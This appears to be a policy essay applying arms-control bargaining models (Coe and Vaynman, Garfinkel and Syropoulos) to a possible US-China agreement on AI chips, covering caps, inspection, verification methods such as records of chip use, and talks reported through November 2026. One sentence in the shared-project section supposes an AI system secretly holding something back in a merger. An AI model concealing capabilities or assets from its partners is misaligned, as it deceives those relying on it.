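Rivals that find an armed peace too expensive could agree to spend less on arms instead of fighting, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Coe and Vaynman find arming even more puzzling than war because, like war, it wastes resources, but nearly every state does it.

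Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse the access needed to verify an arms agreement because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for why states don't reach such agreements is that each fears secret cheating by the other. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by giving its rival enough access to notice cheating at once.

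### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state watches a rival that might arm. In each period, the watching state can offer its rival a share of the disputed stake or act against it by invading, imposing sanctions or buying more arms. The model treats these actions as equivalent because each is a costly way of preserving power. The rival decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret.

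Without an agreement, that state keeps monitors out and arms. Its rival then has two motives for conflict: to limit the shift in power, as in preventive war, and to avoid the cost of the arming, as in a costly peace. An agreement removes both. The watching state offers a larger share of the stake as a reward for not arming, and withdraws it if it detects cheating. This deters cheating when

*d* × (*s* + *t* × (1 − *s*)) × *S* ≥ *d* × *s* × *G* − *k*.

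*d* is the discount factor, *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is the total the agreement saves the two states, *G* is what a cheating state would gain by arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

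The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions. The stake is worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, so the whole stake is worth 20. Conflict would leave the watching state with 15 and its rival with 4, and waste 1. A secret programme costs 0.05 a year, succeeds with probability 0.1, and would raise the rival's expected payoff from 4 to 10. Under the formula, monitors must have at least a 50 per cent chance each year of catching the programme. If the programme succeeded with probability 0.15, they would need an 82 per cent chance. If conflict wasted 2 instead of 1, with the watching state bearing the extra loss, 19 per cent would be enough. An expensive arms race is therefore easier to replace with an agreement than a cheap one, because the states have more savings to share.

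Spies and satellites may be good enough to reach the required level. If they are not, the watched state has to admit inspectors, and a second condition applies. The agreement must leave the watching state at least as well off as if it attacked using what its inspectors had learned, and the watched state at least as well off as if it shut the inspectors out and armed. In the example, an agreement can do both only if the watching state's expected payoff from conflict, which is 15 without inspections, is no more than about 15.45 with them.

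If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose one state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, cheating would lead to the same contest as having no agreement, so the rival would lose nothing by agreeing, and both would avoid the waste of that contest. Coe and Vaynman conclude that secrecy about arms leads to conflict only when the watching state cannot promise not to exploit what it sees. They find similar results when both states can arm.

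### When states have let inspectors in

The model predicts that states will reach agreements without inspection where outsiders can see the arms well enough, agreements with inspection where inspectors would learn little else, and no agreement otherwise. Coe and Vaynman compared these predictions with Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Coe's account of the Iraq War assumed that the United States could not monitor Iraq both perfectly and at no cost. The later article explains why Iraq resisted inspections that might have come close to such monitoring. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. It mainly obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly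 used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to reconcile with Coe's earlier argument that the Bush administration had already decided to stop paying for containment and went to war despite what inspectors found in 2002 and 2003. Because Iraq planned to restart its programmes, inspections would also have had to continue indefinitely.

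The interwar case is more convincing because the same governments managed to limit some forces but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of a new one. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count, since a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could make bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on them, as they did in Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run so low that inspections would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

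During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I), by which time satellites could count missile silos. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections, with a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

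These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure includes spending that the trade-off may not have caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from legislators who reject any treaty they consider too lenient. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents are powerful because the trade-off rules out the inspections that would satisfy them.

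### Can a peace without arms enforce itself?

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, cite a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have no army, including Costa Rica and Iceland. Seven of them have defence or friendship treaties with a country that protects them. Garfinkel and Syropoulos asked when two rivals without a protector could also do without arms, even if neither could punish the other later.

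In their model, each country decides at the same time how much to arm and whether to attack. Part of its output is secure, and a victor can seize the rest. A country that expects peace buys no arms, because they would bring it nothing. Its rival could then win with a token force. The rival would end up with all the exposed output that survives the war, plus what survives of its own secure output. Unarmed peace is stable only if neither country would gain from such an attack.

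The poorer country is the more tempted, since it has less of its own to lose. If *v* is the share of all output that survives a war and *g* is the share that nobody can seize, each country must hold at least

*v* × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *v* × *g*)

of their combined resources. The table applies this condition, which is a simplified version of theirs, to some illustrative values.

| Output that survives a war | Output nobody can seize | Smallest share each country must hold | Can unarmed peace last? |
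|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 80% | No |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | No |
| 80% | 75% | 50% | Only between exact equals |
| 80% | 90% | 29% | Yes, if neither country is much poorer |
| 40% | None | 40% | Yes, between near equals |

Countries can stay at peace unarmed only if war would be very destructive or there is very little to steal. Even then, they may still go to war, because a country that expects an attack does best by arming and fighting. The countries have to talk beforehand so that each expects the other to choose peace.

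The model covers a single period, which makes peace easier. In a long rivalry, an unarmed peace would also require war to cause lasting damage.

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2025 model, equality between rivals makes an unarmed peace more stable but an armed peace less stable. So an agreement that makes rivals more equal could help if they disarm completely but do harm if they disarm only in part.

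### Caps, and what it costs to check them

To reduce the arming burden, an AI agreement could limit either the number of chips a country holds or the computation used to train one model. In the example used throughout, a burden of 3 per cent of output a year makes war cheaper than peace. A cap that halved the burden would make peace cheaper than war, but inspection also costs money, and a decisive war would end the cost of inspection too.

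| Arrangement | Yearly cost of peace | Saving from war, in years of output | Cost of war | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3.0% | 0.57 | 0.40 | War |
| Cap, free inspection | 1.5% | 0.29 | 0.40 | Peace |
| Cap, inspection costs 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.34 | 0.40 | Peace |
| Cap, inspection costs 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.44 | 0.40 | War |
| Cap, inspection costs 0.3% and makes war cheaper | 1.8% | 0.34 | 0.30 | War |

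The cap keeps peace cheaper as long as inspection costs less than about 0.6 per cent of output a year, which is more than half of the BIS's figure for AI investment in the most exposed economies. Coe and Vaynman call inspectors' budgets negligible in most cases compared with the costs of arms and conflict. The cost of inspection is therefore unlikely to make a cap fail.

The last row shows a greater danger. Inspectors who learn where a rival keeps its chips, and what powers and cools them, make an attack easier and so cheaper, and may also help whoever strikes first. With the cap in place and inspection costing nothing, each side expects 9.86 from peace and 9.80 from war, out of a stake worth 20. If inspection raised an attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 50.3 per cent, that gap would disappear.

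The gap is much wider between nuclear powers. If war permanently destroyed half the stake, an attacker would need about a 94 per cent chance of winning to prefer war. Inspectors' findings would be more useful for sabotage, and the victim would have to spend more on guarding its data centres.

A cap can also fail if the rivals spend the savings on arms it does not cover. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade while competition in other arms continued. In the example, the cap saves 1.5 per cent of output a year. If the rivals put more than about 40 per cent of that into uncapped arms, war would again be cheaper than peace.

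Mutual inspection could help even without a cap, by sparing rivals from preparing for the worst. In the earlier deterrence example, states did not know whether an attacker needed four or five times the defender's arms for an even chance of success, so they had to plan for four. If inspection showed that the ratio was five, each could save more than a third of its spending. But inspection might show that the ratio was four, or that the rival was further ahead than anyone had thought. A state that learned this would have a stronger motive for preventive war.

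### Payments, partnership and defence

A side payment changes who bears the arming burden without reducing the total, which matters when the two sides together do better under peace but one of them still prefers war. With the cap and free inspection, peace leaves the rivals 19.715 to share, and each expects 9.8 from war. If the arrangement gives one side 10 and the other 9.715, the side with less will attack. A payment to that side of between 0.085 and 0.2 would leave both better off than war. Without the cap, no payment could do this, because peace would leave only 19.43 to share and the two sides together would expect 19.6 from war.

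The safest way to pay a rival for not arming is in instalments. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the reward works only because the watching state can withdraw it. In the first example of this section, the largest reward that state could offer was worth 1 in total, or 0.05 a year. If it paid the whole sum at the start, its rival could take the money and arm. Payments over time need monitoring as much as a cap does, because the watching state has to know when to stop paying.

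Garfinkel and Syropoulos found a kind of payment that can keep the peace without a promise in return. Suppose two unarmed countries have resources of 25 and 75, a war would destroy 20 per cent of output, and 90 per cent of each country's output is safe from seizure. The poorer country would get 26 by attacking and 25 by keeping the peace. If the richer country gave it 4, the poorer country would get 28.9 by attacking and 29 by keeping the peace, so it would choose peace. The richer country would be willing to pay, since it would expect only 56 from a war in which both armed. Such transfers help only where some division of resources would already support an unarmed peace. Making output more secure can make them less effective, because it improves what the richer country could expect from war.

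The most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for restraining its forces is access to better chips. But China could use the chips to strengthen those forces, and chips are hard to take back after delivery.

A shared project would go further than a cap, because rivals that built one advanced system together would have less reason to pay for two. It could also reduce the fear of a rival's lead, while a cap leaves that fear in place if one side is already ahead. But one partner might secretly keep a second project, just as an AI system might hold something back in a merger, and the government that hosted the shared data centre could seize it. The partners would also learn more about each other than any inspector could, which might be safe while they remained equal but dangerous if the partnership broke up.

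An agreement could also shift spending from attack to defence. In the same deterrence example, if the states gave up enough means of attack to raise the ratio from four to five, each state's spending would fall by more than a third.

A government can improve its defences by repairing its own software and dispersing its own data centres without admitting inspectors, so it avoids the trade-off between transparency and security that the other bargains involve. Agreeing to give up attack is much harder, since a system that finds weaknesses in software can be used for attack or defence. Better defences could also lead a state that relies on the threat of sabotage to carry it out while it still can.

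### Checking an agreement on AI

Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on battleships but perhaps easier than limits on biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this comparison, drawing on work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and unlike anything civilian. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may be in a factory full of commercial secrets. A large cluster of AI chips is a visible industrial site that needs a lot of power and cooling, but the same chips can be used for commercial, scientific, intelligence or military work.

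Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips covered, and let monitors follow it. Undeclared runs above the threshold would be forbidden, but the agreement would set no caps. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories. If the records did not match, the office could ask for access to the site. Both countries would have less to fear from surprise, and neither would have to slow down.

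| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing data centres and their power supply from outside | Large sites | Little by itself, more when combined with other data | Hidden or scattered clusters |
| Records of chip use | Large undeclared runs on covered chips | The pace of a laboratory's experiments, its bottlenecks and breakdowns | Dividing a run among companies or countries |
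| Chips that prove cryptographically how someone used them | Whether a run broke the rules | In principle, nothing about the training process itself | Using chips outside the agreement |
| Visits to a suspect site | Whether the records match the site | Which facilities do national-security work, and how a laboratory operates | Delay or refusal |

Daley does not estimate what any of these measures would cost. The chips that prove how they were used resemble the sensor in the INF Treaty, since both are meant to answer one question and reveal nothing else, a property Daley calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that such methods would withstand a hostile state.

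Better technology does not necessarily make arms control easier. Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors help, because a state that can see enough from outside does not need to send inspectors. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can also extract more military information from what states reveal. Daley applies the point to AI agreements, where a series of individually harmless reports on chip use, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, could show when a laboratory expects its next model. A government must also consider what a rival could infer from the same records years later, with better AI.

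These problems can reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a government to release less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

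The INF Treaty suggests that negotiators can escape this cycle. Within a few years, the superpowers dropped their demands for inspections that neither could accept and agreed on narrower ones that satisfied both. Daley expects only to slow the cycle, and recommends that technical experts from both countries start testing monitoring methods before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists took two decades to do the same for nuclear tests, which would be far too slow for AI.

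A threshold based on computation could also become outdated. More efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the limit, and models can gain new abilities from extra computation after training. Inspectors would be too late if they discovered a forbidden run after the developer had copied the finished model. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such late detection corresponds to a high chance that secret arming succeeds before anyone responds, so monitors would have to be much more reliable.

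Their theory also suggests that the United States and China would see the risks of inspection differently. Inspection exposes less in a country where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites. Most leading American AI developers are private companies, so American data centres may be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones. During the Cold War, the more open United States favoured inspection and the more closed Soviet Union resisted it. But American companies now have trade secrets and military customers to protect.

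A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has no reason to give its rival a warning. Daley assumes neither country expects this and says the analysis can't show whether a bargaining range exists. The arrangement is therefore most plausible in a long stalemate, which is also when the cost of the race would matter most.

### What governments had agreed by the end of November 2026

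The United States and China have begun to talk about AI without limiting what either spends on it. When Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

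An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would address war caused by missing information. Exchanging test methods might make models safer. But neither step would reduce the number of chips that either country buys.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, was more general and said Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained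 how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This understanding might stay vague partly because of the trade-off between transparency and security. To check that a person had approved an attack, inspectors would need to see inside a rival's command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. The understanding may still be useful if each government wants to keep people in charge for its own reasons, but it would not make an armed peace cheaper.

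American chip policy limits only China's computing power. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built up their own chip industry. He expects China to remain years behind. China is paying to replace chips that it could have bought more cheaply. Like other sanctions, a one-sided limit can raise the total cost of peace even if it slows one rival.

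Trump has ruled out the kind of agreement that would lower the burden of staying armed. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that the technology needed careful watching. Amodei has called for pacing frontier AI development, but his call binds nobody. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese spending would continue, and the American government might fear losing its lead. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to stay in control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

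Trade agreements could make war less attractive without limiting AI, because a war would end the trade. The United States and China have set up a Board of Trade to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Even if the cuts were worth a tenth of the goods' value, they would add only $6 billion a year to the value of peace. If just 5 per cent of the largest American companies' planned investment counted as arming, it would add six times as much to the arming burden. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
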